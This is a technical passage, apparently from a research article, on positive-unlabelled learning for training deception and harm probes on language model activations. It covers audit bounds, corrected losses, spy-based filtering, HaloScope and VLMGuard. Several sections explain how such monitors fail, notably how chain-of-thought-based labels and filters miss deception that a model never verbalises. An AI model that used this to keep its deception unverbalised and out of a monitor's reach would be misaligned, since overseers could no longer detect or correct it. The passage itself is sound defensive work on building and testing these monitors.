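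An auditor's sensitivity is the share of positives that the auditor flags. For an auditor who never flags a negative, as in the table, halving the sensitivity doubles the limit.

| Examples audited, none flagged | Upper limit on π, perfect auditor | Upper limit on π, sensitivity of 60% |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | 16% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 4.9% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 1.7% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 0.5% |

These sample sizes are manageable, and they may be enough for a difference of means. In the earlier two-coordinate example, a π of 4% turned the vector by only about 1°, so contamination would be a minor concern if an audit of 300 answers found no positives.

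An audit that finds no hidden positives is not evidence of their absence if the auditor can't detect them. In *Catching One in Five*, Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026) studied an AI agent that takes food and drink orders. Its automatic quality gate flagged none of 100 conversations in which human reviewers confirmed 23 distinct defects. The gate responded only to crashes and a few fixed checks, so it couldn't flag other kinds of defects. Zhang and colleagues point out that in such a case no correction can recover the true rate from a flagged share of zero.

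### Correcting for an imperfect auditor

An auditor who sometimes flags negatives needs a different correction. Specificity is the share of negatives that the auditor correctly leaves unflagged. If f is the share of the sample that the auditor flags, then

π = (f + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Rogan and Gladen published this formula in 1978. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to language models that grade answers, and adds a confidence interval that accounts for uncertainty in the auditor's error rates.

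*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) reports realistic error rates for a different task. An automatic judge of whether two review comments were similar correctly classified 61 of 70 similar pairs and 91 of 94 dissimilar ones, a sensitivity of 0.871 and a specificity of 0.968. If an auditor with these error rates flagged 60 of 1,000 contrast examples, the corrected estimate of the share of hidden positives would be (0.06 − 0.032)/0.839, or about 3.3%, and about half of the flags would be false alarms.

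Lee and colleagues' method gives a 95% confidence interval of 0% to about 7% for this estimate. Nearly all the uncertainty comes from the specificity, which was estimated from only three errors on 94 known negatives. When positives are rare, even a small false alarm rate produces as many flags as the positives do, so researchers should calibrate the auditor mostly on known negatives. Lee and colleagues' rule calls for about eight times as many known negatives as known positives in this example.

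If the auditor flags less than 3.2% of the sample, the formula gives a negative number, and *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* sets the estimate to zero. A zero estimate doesn't show that the contrast set is clean. The correction also becomes unstable when sensitivity plus specificity is close to 1, as *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns, because the formula then divides by a number close to zero.

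Having people check contrast examples directly may be better than having them calibrate an automatic auditor. Lee and colleagues work out when the auditor gives a more precise estimate for the same number of human labels. If its sensitivity and specificity are equal, both must exceed about 97% for this when the share of hidden positives (π) is 4%, and about 99% when it is 1%.

The correction stays valid even if positives are more common in the calibration data than in the contrast set, but the auditor's error rates must be the same in both. Selection bias can make them differ too. Suppose an auditor catches 87% of the labelled positives used for calibration but only 30% of the hidden ones, which are subtler. If the true π is 10%, the auditor would flag 5.9% of the contrast set, and the corrected estimate would be 3.2%.

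### When the two estimates disagree

Suppose the score-based estimate is 2.5%, but careful reviewers find 60 deceptive answers in a random sample of 300, or 20%. Under SCAR, 2.5% would be an upper bound on the share of hidden positives, and chance can't explain so large a gap. Either the hidden positives differ from the labelled ones, or the reviewers are flagging answers that don't meet the definition behind the original labels.

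Rereading the 60 answers helps settle which it is. If they are genuine, the researcher can also test SCAR directly by comparing the share of them that passes the cutoff with the share of labelled positives that does. If 3 of the 60 (5%) pass, compared with 40% of the labelled positives, SCAR is clearly false. Unlike the test described earlier, this comparison doesn't require a value for π.

A score-based estimate can be well above the audit's and still be consistent with it, because the ratio is only an upper bound. If scores give 10% and an audit gives 1%, many honest answers may be passing the cutoff, or the auditor may be missing deceptive ones. The contrast examples that pass the cutoff are the ones to check more closely. Under SCAR, with the earlier pass rates of 40% and 4%, nearly all of them would be deceptive if π were 10%, and about one in ten if π were 1%.

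Agreement between the estimates is reassuring only if the auditor can catch positives that the original labels missed. If the same monitor supplied the labels and carried out the audit, and it flags deception only when the chain of thought mentions deceiving, both estimates could be near zero even when the contrast set contains many examples of unverbalised deception.

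## Can a probe be trained correctly on positives and unlabelled examples?

A researcher who has an estimate of π can correct a difference of means by dividing it by 1 − π. Under SCAR, contamination multiplies the clean vector by 1 − π, so the division restores its full length if the estimate is right. If the true π is 30% but the researcher uses 20%, the corrected vector is 0.7/0.8, or about 88%, of its proper length.

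Dividing by a number never changes the direction, so it can't undo a turn caused by selection bias. That takes information about the hidden positives themselves, which an audit can supply. If reviewers find some hidden positives in a random sample of the contrast set, the average activation of those examples is an estimate of μH. The contrast set's average is μC = (1 − π)μN + πμH, so

μN = (μC − πμH) / (1 − π)

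and μP − μN is the clean vector. In the earlier two-coordinate example, π was 30%, the contrast set averaged (0.6, 0) and the hidden positives averaged (2, 0). Subtracting 0.3 × (2, 0) leaves (0, 0), the true average of the negatives, and the vector returns to (2, 2).

The researcher can also add the audited examples to the positives. If the overt and hidden kinds have equal weight, the positives average (2, 1), and the vector's angle to the deception axis falls from 45° to about 27°.

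This method uses an audit more efficiently than deleting the positives the audit finds. Of the 940 presumed honest answers, 40 are deceptive. A random sample of 300 would contain about 13 of these, and deleting them would leave about 27 in the contrast set. Subtracting the average of the 13 with weight π corrects for all 40, provided that the reviewers can recognise every kind of deception.

Averaging thirteen examples gives only a rough estimate of a mean with thousands of coordinates, but the formula multiplies the error by π/(1 − π), or about 0.04. If all coordinates vary equally, this adds about 1% to the squared error from having only 60 labelled positives.

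### Rescaling a probe's probabilities

For trained probes, the classic correction comes from Elkan and Noto (2008), in *Learning Classifiers from Only Positive and Unlabeled Data*. They consider a single sample from one population, in which some of the positives have labels. A classifier trained to separate labelled from unlabelled examples estimates g(x), the probability that an example has a label. Only positives have labels, and under SCAR each has the same chance c of having one, so

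g(x) = c × Pr(positive | x)

Dividing the output by c therefore gives the probability that the example is positive. In the example of 1,000 answers, reviewers recognised 60 of the 100 deceptive ones, so c is 0.6. An output of 0.3 means a 50% chance of deception, and even a blatant lie should get an output of no more than 0.6. The order of the examples stays the same, but the output threshold for "more likely deceptive than not" moves from 0.5 to 0.3.

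Elkan and Noto estimate c, the probability that a positive example is labelled, as the classifier's average output on held-out labelled positives. This is exact only if every positive example has a true probability of 1 of being positive, an assumption that Kiryo, Niu and colleagues (2017) call unrealistic in *Positive-Unlabeled Learning with Non-Negative Risk Estimator*. If c were 0.6 and the true probabilities for the positives averaged 0.8, the estimate of c would be 0.48, and the rescaled probabilities would be 25% too high.

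A second method includes each unlabelled example in the training data twice, once as a positive and once as a negative. The positive copy's weight is the probability that the example is positive, which Elkan and Noto compute from g(x) and c. The negative copy's weight is one minus that probability.

They tested both methods on a database of proteins. The labelled set had 2,453 positives, and the unlabelled set had 4,906 records, of which 348 (7%) were positives they had already identified by hand.

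| Training method | AUROC | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| True labels | 0.9912 | 0.9472 |
| Unlabelled as negatives, with a rescaled threshold | 0.9895 | 0.9308 |
| Weighted copies | 0.9899 | 0.9422 |

Treating the unlabelled records as negatives hardly affected the ranking, so the corrections could improve it only slightly. The weighted copies did close most of the gap in F1.

Safety data often don't come from a single sample. A researcher may take the positives from role-play prompts and the contrast set from a chat log, which Elkan and Noto call the case-control setting. The proportion of labelled examples then depends on how many of each the researcher chose to collect, and the correction applies to the odds instead. With nP labelled positives and nU contrast examples,

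Pr(positive | x) = π × (nU / nP) × g(x) / (1 − g(x))

Suppose there are 1,000 labelled positives and 1,000 unlabelled examples from the chat log, and 4% of the chat log is positive (π = 0.04). A probe output of 0.9 is odds of 9 to 1, and multiplying 9 by π gives a 36% chance that an example from the chat log is positive. The formula still assumes that the labelled positives are a random sample of all positives (SCAR), and role-played lies may well violate that assumption.

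### A loss function that allows for hidden positives

Rescaling adjusts a probe after training. Unbiased PU learning changes what the training minimises.

Let f be the probe's score for an example. Let ℓ(f, +1) be the penalty, or loss, for that score if the example is positive, and ℓ(f, −1) the loss if it is negative. In a population where a fraction π is positive, the expected loss with correct labels is

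πE_P[ℓ(f, +1)] + (1 − π)E_N[ℓ(f, −1)]

where E_P and E_N are averages over positives and true negatives. Nobody has a clean sample of negatives, but under SCAR the contrast set is a mixture of negatives and positives like the labelled ones. If E_U is the average over the contrast set, then

E_U[ℓ(f, −1)] = (1 − π)E_N[ℓ(f, −1)] + πE_P[ℓ(f, −1)]

Solving this for the negatives' term and substituting it into the first formula gives the unbiased PU risk:

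πE_P[ℓ(f, +1)] + E_U[ℓ(f, −1)] − πE_P[ℓ(f, −1)]

The second term penalises high scores for everything in the contrast set, including hidden positives. The third term uses the labelled positives to estimate how much of that penalty comes from hidden positives, and subtracts that amount.

For logistic regression, ℓ(f, +1) − ℓ(f, −1) is simply −f, so the risk becomes

E_U[log(1 + e^f)] − πE_P[f]

A linear probe's average score on the labelled positives equals its score on their average activation. The only information the corrected loss uses from the labelled positives is therefore their average activation.

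When its assumptions hold, PU learning can have a tighter guarantee than learning from confirmed negatives. Kiryo and colleagues cite a condition for this, proved in earlier work. With 60 labelled positives and 5,000 unlabelled examples at a π of 4%, the condition holds up to about 2,500 confirmed negatives. The guarantee covers only certain losses and models that aren't too flexible.

### Why the corrected loss can fall without limit

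As described earlier, a linear probe with more coordinates than examples can fit almost anything. Suppose it gives every labelled positive a score of t and every contrast example, hidden positives included, a score of −t. The corrected loss is then

log(1 + e^−t) − πt

When π is 4%, the training loss is about −0.4 at t = 10 and −4 at t = 100. The true expected loss can never be negative, but training can keep lowering the training loss by increasing t, even though the probe has memorised every hidden positive as a negative.

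The problem arises because E_U[ℓ(f, −1)] − πE_P[ℓ(f, −1)] is supposed to estimate the loss on true negatives, which can't be below zero. Kiryo and colleagues therefore replace this difference with zero whenever it is negative:

πE_P[ℓ(f, +1)] + max{0, E_U[ℓ(f, −1)] − πE_P[ℓ(f, −1)]}

The result is slightly biased upwards, but the bias shrinks exponentially as the samples grow.

This limits how low the loss can go, but the memorising probe is still a good solution by that measure because its loss is close to zero. Kiryo and colleagues' training algorithm also counteracts the memorising by taking a step that raises the difference again when it falls too low on a batch of examples.

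They demonstrated the problem by training classifiers to separate even from odd handwritten digits, using 100 labelled positives and 59,900 unlabelled images. For a linear model with 784 inputs, the unbiased and non-negative versions gave identical results. For a neural network with about 100 times as many parameters, the unbiased version's training loss went negative and its test loss rose, while the non-negative version finished with the lowest test loss. A linear probe with 4,096 coordinates and a few hundred training examples is closer to the neural network case than to the linear one.

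The usual penalty on large weights also stops the fall, because it grows with the square of the weights while the corrected loss falls only in proportion to them. The probe then depends heavily on the penalty's strength. Deception probes are often trained with such a penalty already. For example, *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026) reproduces a published deception probe for Llama 3.3 70B using ordinary logistic regression with a penalty strength of 10.

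### Ranking survives, but thresholds do not

Under SCAR, a researcher can look for the best ranking without knowing π at all. Menon, van Rooyen and colleagues (2015), in *Learning from Corrupted Binary Labels via Class-Probability Estimation*, proved this for a general class of label errors. For a contaminated contrast set, their result becomes

observed AUROC = (1 − π) × true AUROC + π/2

Under SCAR, a comparison between a labelled positive and a hidden one is equally likely to go either way, so these comparisons contribute the π/2 term. Contamination moves every probe's AUROC towards 0.5 but never changes which of two probes has the higher AUROC. The same formula holds for the balanced error, the average of the error rates on the two classes.

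The formula applies to any probe, but logistic regression minimises its own loss rather than maximising AUROC. Menon and colleagues' guarantee for such training requires a sufficiently rich class of models, and linear probes may not be rich enough. As described earlier, contamination under SCAR leaves the direction of logistic regression unchanged when both classes are Gaussian with the same covariance. When the covariances differ, contamination can change the direction of an ordinary probe. Training with the unbiased PU risk can also correct the direction, because with enough data this risk equals the loss that correct labels would give.

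Otherwise, these corrections mainly give linear probes better thresholds and probabilities. Menon and colleagues give evidence that balanced error is essentially the only classification measure whose best threshold is unaffected by contamination. The best threshold for accuracy or F1 generally depends on how contaminated the data is.

Thresholds matter a great deal for a monitor that has to keep false alarms rare. The share of the contrast set that a probe flags is

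(1 − π) × false alarm rate + π × share of positives caught

Suppose a researcher wants a false alarm rate of 1% and sets the threshold so that the probe flags 1% of the contrast set. If 4% of the set are hidden positives (π = 4%), the probe can catch at most a quarter of them, even if every example it flags is a positive. A probe that catches 80% of positives with an actual false alarm rate of 1% would flag about 4.2% of the set, so the researcher should set the threshold to flag that share. The apparent extra false alarms would be correct detections.

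### Correcting for selection bias

Selection bias removes the protection for rankings. If e(x) is the chance that reviewers label a positive with activation x, then

Pr(labelled | x) = e(x) × Pr(positive | x)

*Double logistic regression approach to biased positive-unlabeled data* (2022) points out that an example can have a small probability of being labelled even when it has a large probability of being positive. Suppose a slanted assessment is 90% likely to be deceptive, but reviewers label only 20% of deceptive answers like it. It then has an 18% chance of being labelled. A blunter answer that is only 40% likely to be deceptive has a 32% chance if reviewers label 80% of deceptive answers like it. A probe trained on these labels would rank the blunter answer higher, even though it is less likely to be deceptive.

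The order stays the same if reviewers are always more likely to label positives that are easier to distinguish from negatives, because both factors then rise together.

An audited sample can correct logistic regression as well as a difference of means. The derivation in *Single-sample versus case-control sampling scheme for Positive Unlabeled data* (2023) starts from an identity that holds with or without SCAR. Ordinary training penalises each hidden positive as a negative, so the correction subtracts that penalty and adds the one for a positive. With logistic loss, the two changes together come to −f. If q is the fraction of all the data that consists of hidden positives, then

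correct loss = ordinary loss − q × average score of the hidden positives

For a linear probe, that average score depends only on μH. A researcher with audited estimates of q and μH can therefore correct the loss without knowing why the reviewers missed those examples. The corrected loss can still fall without limit when data are scarce, so training also needs a penalty on large weights.

Without audited examples, a researcher can weight the labelled ones. *Beyond the Selected Completely At Random Assumption* uses the chance e(x), called the propensity score, for this purpose. A labelled positive with a 20% chance of a label stands for five positives, four of them hidden. Training therefore counts it five times as a positive and subtracts four times its loss as a negative:

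Σ_labelled [(1/e)ℓ(f, +1) − (1/e − 1)ℓ(f, −1)] + Σ_unlabelled ℓ(f, −1)

Suppose 1,000 answers include 50 flat lies and 50 misleading half-truths, and reviewers label 80% of the lies but only 20% of the half-truths. The labelled positives are then 40 lies and 10 half-truths. Weighting each labelled lie by 1/0.8 and each labelled half-truth by 1/0.2 restores the totals to 50 of each. The subtracted weights add up to 10 lies and 40 half-truths, which matches the number of each left unlabelled in the contrast set.

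It is hard to estimate e(x), the probability that a deceptive answer x is labelled. If reviewers label 20% of a certain kind of answer as deceptive, all answers of that kind may be deceptive, each with a 20% chance of being labelled, or only 20% may be deceptive, with every one labelled. Bekker and Davis therefore note that learning needs further assumptions when the labelling process is unknown.

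One approach fits two logistic regressions together, one predicting whether an example is positive and the other whether a positive gets labelled. *Learning from Positive and Unlabeled Data under the Selected At Random Assumption* (2018) tested it on standard machine-learning datasets with some labels artificially removed. When the chance of being labelled depended on a single feature, assuming that all positives were equally likely to be labelled hurt performance, while estimating each example's chance worked nearly as well as using the true value. With real reviewers, that chance probably depends on more than one feature.

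*Learning from biased positive-unlabeled data via threshold calibration* argues that existing methods either have to estimate propensity scores or assume too much, and proposes a different assumption about labelling.

If reviewers never label some kind of deception, e(x) is zero and weighting can't recover it. The labelled data contain no example to weight, and they look the same as they would if those answers were honest. A probe trained on chain-of-thought labels therefore needs new positives from another source to cover deception that the model never verbalises. A very small e(x) is also a problem, because if reviewers label 1% of some kind of deception, each labelled example gets a weight of 100 and one or two can dominate the result.

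### PU methods in 2025 and 2026

Recent research has concentrated on image classifiers that learn their own representations. Zhao, Tu and colleagues (2025) compared their method, NcPU, with earlier ones in *Noisy-Pair Robust Representation Alignment for Positive-Unlabeled Learning*. For the CIFAR-100 comparison, they divided this collection of small photographs into two classes and used 1,000 labelled positives for training.

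| Method | Accuracy on CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|
| Unlabelled as negatives | 50.36% |
| Unbiased PU risk | 61.44% |
| Non-negative PU risk | 72.00% |
| Best earlier method without extra negatives | 75.39% |
| NcPU | 88.28% |
| Full supervision | 89.65% |

When unlabelled photographs were treated as negatives, the trained network classified almost everything as negative and had an F1 of about 2 out of 100. Earlier methods that used no extra negatives trailed full supervision by at least 14.26 percentage points, and NcPU reduced the gap to 1.37 points.

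NcPU alternates between updating its guessed labels for the unlabelled examples and training the network to give similar representations to examples that appear to share a class. Its loss limits the influence of pairs that probably belong to different classes. A fully supervised network with the same loss reached 94.56%, about 6 points more than NcPU. On satellite images of damaged buildings, NcPU's F1 was 64.84, compared with 73.32 for full supervision.

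These gains may not carry over to probes, because NcPU improves the representation, whereas a probe uses the language model's existing activations. Zhao and colleagues left extensions beyond images to future work.

*Angular Regularization for Positive-Unlabeled Learning on the Hypersphere* (Sevetlidis, Pavlidis and Gasteratos, 2025) describes AngularPU, a method that comes closer to learning a concept direction. A network learns one direction for the positive class and scores each example by its cosine with that direction. Training also spreads the unlabelled examples apart, and it needs no estimate of π. But the supporting theory assumes that negatives point evenly in all directions. Jorgensen and colleagues' work on mean-centring suggests that language model activations share a large common offset, so that assumption would fail without at least some preprocessing.

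Two other papers address conditions common in safety data. *Focused PU learning from imbalanced data* (2026) develops a non-negative loss for imbalanced classes and hidden positives that are hard to distinguish from negatives. *PU classification under Non-SCAR* (2026) combines logistic regression with clustering to look for reliable negatives when SCAR fails.

### Uses in generative models

Two projects from 2026 apply these losses to generative models. In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) built a language model whose predictions pass through a layer of named concepts. To label the training text, they first trained an annotator with 33,732 possible labels, including eight for alignment-relevant categories. The annotator's training examples recorded which concepts a passage had but never confirmed that a concept was absent, so the researchers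 treated unrecorded concepts as unlabelled, not absent, and included a non-negative PU loss.

They also avoided judging the annotator by its precision, the share of its predictions that match the labels, because a correct prediction counts as an error if the original labels missed the concept. Instead, they had a language model rate how relevant each predicted concept was to its passage, from 1 to 5. The predictions averaged 2.94, and the original labels averaged 3.50. These ratings measure the annotator as a whole and don't show how much the PU loss contributed.

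In *Asymptotically Exact Negative Guidance of Diffusion Models via Positive-Unlabeled Learning*, Takagi and Sugiyama (2026) study negative guidance, which steers a diffusion model away from unwanted content as it generates images by gradually removing noise. Their method trains a small classifier while the images form, using examples of the unwanted content as positives and the model's unfinished images as unlabelled data. Some of those unfinished images contain the unwanted content, just as some ordinary answers in a contrast set may be deceptive.

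The unbiased PU risk worked in an experiment that steered Stable Diffusion away from Van Gogh's style. An independent detector gave the steered images an average probability of 0.235 of having the style, about the same as the 0.238 it gave ordinary outputs selected for lacking it.

In another experiment, Takagi and Sugiyama trained a linear probe on a diffusion network's internal features, with 200 positives per unwanted class and 128 unlabelled images. Because the samples were so small, they replaced the PU risk with ordinary cross-entropy, the loss used in logistic regression. They knew the alternatives, since Sugiyama also worked on the non-negative PU risk. They argue that cross-entropy worked because their procedure removes unwanted images as it runs, so the unlabelled set becomes increasingly clean, which does not happen with a fixed contrast set.

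No published study appears to have tested these corrections on probes for deception or harm in language model activations. *PU-Lie* (2025) applies PU learning to deception in diplomatic dialogues, which is a different task from detecting deception by the model itself. Under SCAR, the corrections should in theory improve a linear probe's thresholds but barely change its AUROC, so a study that reported only AUROC could miss the improvement.

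## Can hidden positives be found and removed?

Dividing by 1 − π or subtracting a loss term corrects for hidden positives but leaves them in the contrast set. A more direct remedy, which PU researchers call the two-step approach, is to find and remove them. A researcher scores every contrast example by how closely it resembles the labelled positives, removes those with high scores, and trains a new classifier on the labelled positives and the remaining contrast examples. For deception, the scores can come from an ordinary probe trained with the whole contrast set as negatives.

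Robust averages discard examples that lie far from the mean. A two-step filter measures examples along one particular direction, so it can pick out a hidden positive that is no farther from the mean than a typical honest answer. But it relies on a strong assumption, stated by Bekker and Davis, that all positives resemble the labelled ones and that negatives are very different from them.

### Planting spies to set the cutoff

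The filter needs a cutoff, but the scores of hidden positives are unknown. To set one, Liu, Lee and colleagues (2002), in *Partially Supervised Classification of Text Documents*, moved a random 10% of the labelled positives, which they called spies, into the unlabelled set. They then trained a classifier that initially treated the unlabelled set as negative and looked at the spies' scores. If hidden positives score like the spies, most of them will also exceed a cutoff that most spies exceed.

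Liu and colleagues set the cutoff so that a small share of the spies score below it. If they used the lowest spy score instead, a single odd document could make the cutoff so low that hardly any negatives would fall below it. The simpler rule is still in use. *Better Protein Function Prediction by Modeling Survivorship Bias* (2026) describes a version that plants 20% of the positives as spies and uses the lowest spy score as the cutoff.

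Under SCAR, a hidden positive and k spies are equally likely to be ranked in any order, so the hidden positive scores below all the spies, and this rule misses it, with probability 1/(k + 1). In the example with 60 recognised deceptive answers and 40 missed ones, planting 10% of the recognised answers gives six spies, which would leave about a seventh of the 40, or six answers, in the contrast set. Twelve spies would reduce this to about three. The probability is the same however poor the classifier is, but a poor classifier discards more honest answers.

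A classifier that memorises its training data cannot find hidden positives, because it learns to give low scores to everything in the unlabelled set, whether spies, hidden positives or honest answers. Xu, Li and colleagues (2019) make this objection to using older selection methods with deep networks in *Revisiting Sample Selection Approach to Positive-Unlabeled Learning*. It applies equally to a linear probe trained on a few hundred examples with thousands of coordinates each. One way to avoid the problem is to split the contrast set into parts and score each part with a probe trained on the others.

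Liu and colleagues tested the spy method on 30 datasets made from newsgroup posts and university web pages. The table gives average F1 scores, out of 100, for a naive Bayes classifier that treated the unlabelled documents as negatives and for the full spy method.

| Average number of labelled positives | Hidden positives in the unlabelled set | Unlabelled as negatives | Spy method |
|---|---|---|---|
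| 405 | about 18% | 43.93 | 76.61 |
| 405 | about 8% | 60.66 | 76.93 |
| 1,013 | about 12% | 73.81 | 81.85 |
| 1,013 | about 5% | 72.09 | 73.61 |

The gain was large when hidden positives were common but small at 5%, where accuracy fell slightly, from 95.94% to 95.28%. Part of the gain may come from a better threshold rather than a better ranking, since F1 depends on both. The hidden documents were a random subset of the same class as the labelled ones, so SCAR held by design.

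According to Xu and colleagues, reweighting the unlabelled data soon replaced selecting negatives in this way, after it performed significantly better in comparisons. They revived selection by picking likely positives out of the unlabelled set during training and adding them to the labelled ones. The positives a network identifies most reliably lie far from the boundary between the classes, so they are a biased sample. Xu and colleagues therefore used them only in the part of the loss that rewards high scores for positives, and left them out of the estimate of the loss on negatives.

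### Weighting examples instead of deleting them

Deletion also removes the honest answers that look most deceptive. Suppose honest and deceptive answers have bell-shaped score distributions two standard deviations apart, and the filter deletes every answer above a cutoff that six in seven deceptive answers exceed. It removes about 34 of the 40 hidden positives and about 158 of the 900 honest answers, which lowers the contamination rate from 4.3% to 0.8%. But the remaining honest answers have an unusually low average score, so the gap between the positives and the contrast set is about 15% too large. Without the filter, it would have been only 4% too small.

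Weighting avoids this. If p(x) is the probability that contrast example x is positive, each example can count with weight 1 − p(x):

μN = Σ (1 − p(x)) a(x) / Σ (1 − p(x))

Weighting each answer by the probability that it is honest gives the exact average of the true negatives, provided the probabilities are correct and there is enough data. Ambiguous honest answers lose some weight, but ambiguous deceptive answers keep some, which makes up for the loss. Hammoudeh and Lowd use such weights to build what they call a surrogate negative set. They warn that the model estimating the weights may memorise the hidden positives.

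When a concept comes in degrees, the weights can measure how strongly each example shows it. *Unsupervised Concept Vector Extraction for Bias Control in LLMs* (2025) applied this idea, called weighted mean difference, to gender. As Cyberey, Ji and Evans (2026) explain in *White-Box Sensitivity Auditing with Steering Vectors*, each prompt gets a disparity score, the difference between the model's probabilities for feminine and masculine outputs. The method subtracts the average activation on neutral prompts from every activation, then weights each result by its prompt's disparity score. Strongly gendered prompts therefore count for much more than nearly neutral ones, whereas a difference of means gives every prompt in a set the same weight.

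The 2025 paper compared the two methods on eight models. In Qwen-7B, the difference of means represented masculine prompts poorly, and some of them fell on the female side of the vector. The weights come from the model's own output probabilities, so they don't require human labels. Deception has no output that is as easy to measure, but a judge's score from 0 to 100, like the one Luikham used, could serve as a weight.

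### HaloScope: looking for outliers without labels

Another way to choose what to remove is to look for unusual examples, which requires no labelled positives. *Focused PU learning from imbalanced data* notes that the first of the two steps can be treated as anomaly detection. Du, Xiao and Li (2024), in *HaloScope*, did this with language model activations to detect hallucinations, meaning untruthful answers. HaloScope treats a collection of unlabelled answers like a contaminated contrast set, with the hallucinations as hidden positives. It works as follows:

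1. Take the activation on the last token of each answer, and subtract the average over all answers.
2. Apply singular value decomposition, which finds the directions along which the activations vary most. The first singular vector v₁ is the direction of unit length with the largest sum of squared projections.
3. Give each activation f the membership score (f · v₁)². With several singular vectors, average the squared projections, each multiplied by its singular value.
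4. Treat answers above a threshold as hallucinated and the others as truthful, and train a small neural network to separate the two groups.

The score is squared because the sign of a singular vector is arbitrary. Du and colleagues reason that if most answers are truthful, the average is close to them and hallucinations are farther away.

Suppose v₁ points along the gap between the two class averages, and the gap has length Δ. Hallucinated answers then lie on average (1 − π)Δ from the overall mean, and truthful ones πΔ on the other side. If both classes vary equally, their average squared projections differ by (1 − 2π)Δ². So the score works best when hallucinations are rare, and fails when they make up half the data (π = 1/2).

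But rare examples have little influence on v₁. With 940 answers, 4% of them hidden positives, and 4,096 coordinates that otherwise vary equally and independently, random matrix theory implies that v₁ starts to turn towards the hidden positives only if they lie more than about seven standard deviations from honest answers. In real activations, topic or length may cause more variation than truthfulness, in which case v₁ would follow topic or length instead.

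The original results were nevertheless good. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, HaloScope reached an AUROC of 0.786 with Llama 2 7B, close to the 0.810 of a classifier trained on true labels. But Du and colleagues used a validation set of 100 labelled questions to choose the layer, the number of singular vectors and the threshold. By their description of the split, only about 513 TruthfulQA questions remained as unlabelled data.

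Later comparisons are less favourable to HaloScope. *OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026), which two of HaloScope's developers worked on, compared 16 detectors under the same conditions. The table gives average AUROCs on eight question-answering datasets with Llama 3.1 8B.

| Detector | What it uses | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| HaloScope | Activations, with estimated labels | 0.606 |
| Perplexity | How improbable the model found its own answer; no training | 0.760 |
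| MIND | Activations, with unsupervised training | 0.775 |
| SAPLMA | Activations, with true labels | 0.810 |

The benchmark's version of HaloScope averages activations over the whole answer and takes them from the final layer by default. The original used the last token and worked best in the middle layers, so the comparison may understate how well a tuned version performs. *SpanUQ* (2026) reports a much higher average AUROC of 0.820 for HaloScope, but its version is an ordinary logistic regression on compressed activations, trained on about 17,000 examples. That version scored 11.1 points below the paper's own method.

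Hallucinations may also be too varied for a few directions to capture. *FLaG* (2026) attributes them to a mixture of failure mechanisms and tries to learn the groups separately.

### VLMGuard: what the second classifier adds

The 2026 version of *VLMGuard* (Fang, Chen and colleagues) applies the same procedure to malicious prompts for vision-language models, which take images as well as text. Only 0.5% of the unlabelled prompts were malicious in the main experiments. The average AUROC over three settings was 0.930 with LLaVA and 0.948 with Qwen2.5-VL 7B. GPT-5.4, a much more capable model, scored 0.894 when asked to judge the prompts.

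VLMGuard also shows why it helps to train a classifier after scoring the examples. Fang and colleagues paraphrased harmless prompts by translating them into another language and back. The paraphrases kept their meaning, but their projection scores rose, and many overlapped with the scores of malicious prompts. The classifier trained on those same scores separated the two groups much better. Fang and colleagues suggest that the main singular vectors also pick up phrasing, length and templates, and that the classifier can use the rest of the activation to discount these features.

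It is less clear how much VLMGuard learns from the hidden malicious prompts. In one test, the unlabelled set contained only one malicious prompt among roughly a thousand, and the AUROC was still 0.882. Any sizeable group of suspects must then have been almost all unusual harmless prompts, so the classifier may have learned to recognise unusual prompts in general. To test a related concern, Fang and colleagues added 200 harmless but atypical exam questions to the training data and another 200 to the test data. The classifier correctly gave the added test questions low scores.

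The tuning may matter more, because VLMGuard's settings come from 100 labelled examples. At the usual rate of 0.5% malicious prompts, the same unlabelled set would contain about five. If even a tenth of the labelled examples were malicious, they outnumbered the malicious prompts the method was supposed to find.

### Finding label errors with a sparse autoencoder

Kantamneni and colleagues found label errors in CoLA, a dataset of sentences labelled grammatical or ungrammatical, while examining what their probes had learned. One sparse autoencoder feature seemed to respond to ungrammatical text. Many sentences that were labelled grammatical but activated this feature were actually ungrammatical. If the concept being located is ungrammaticality, these mislabelled sentences are hidden positives in the contrast set.

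Kantamneni and colleagues later found that ordinary logistic regression could also identify such sentences, without a sparse autoencoder. In a dataset of human and AI-written text, a sparse autoencoder feature that responded mainly to punctuation led them to notice that the AI texts more often ended in a full stop. They reached the same conclusion by running a logistic regression probe over 2.8 million tokens of general text and looking at where it responded most.

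The autoencoder did have one advantage on the CoLA sentences where a vote of three language models contradicted the original label. Its single feature agreed with the vote more often than a probe using 128 features, and that probe agreed considerably more often than logistic regression on the full activation. This is probably because the autoencoder was trained without the CoLA labels. They were used only to select the feature, so their errors could have little effect on it. Logistic regression fits thousands of weights to those labels, so it can learn any errors that follow a pattern.

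### Why a filter can repeat the labels' mistakes

A filter trained on labelled positives finds hidden positives that resemble them. Under selection bias, those are the harmless ones.

To see this, suppose a share r of the contrast set consists of positives like the labelled ones, and a share q consists of another kind. Measured from the average true negative, the difference of means is

d = (1 − r)μP − qμH

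where μH is the average of the other kind. Suppose a perfect filter now removes every positive of the labelled kind and nothing else. The other kind then makes up q/(1 − r) of what remains, and the new difference of means is

μP − qμH / (1 − r) = d / (1 − r)

This is the old vector multiplied by a number. If r is 10% and q is 20%, the filter reduces the contamination rate from 30% to 22% and makes the vector 11% longer without changing its direction. All of the error in direction came from the other kind of hidden positive, which the filter doesn't remove.

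An imperfect filter can make the contamination worse. In the earlier three-coordinate example, where 20% of the contrast set was a different kind of deception, the probe's average score was 9.8 for labelled positives, 0 for honest answers and −1 for hidden positives. A filter that removes high scorers will therefore remove honest answers at a higher rate than hidden positives. If each coordinate has a standard deviation of 1 and the contrast set has 1,000 answers, discarding the top 200 removes about 173 honest answers and 27 hidden positives, which raises the contamination rate from 20% to almost 22%.

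Spies would not reveal the problem because they come from the labelled positives. They would score about 9.8, and a cutoff based on their scores would be far above most of the hidden positives. Clustering can fail in the same way. Bekker and Davis describe a method that groups all the examples and treats every cluster without a labelled positive as reliable negatives, which would include a cluster made up entirely of unverbalised deception.

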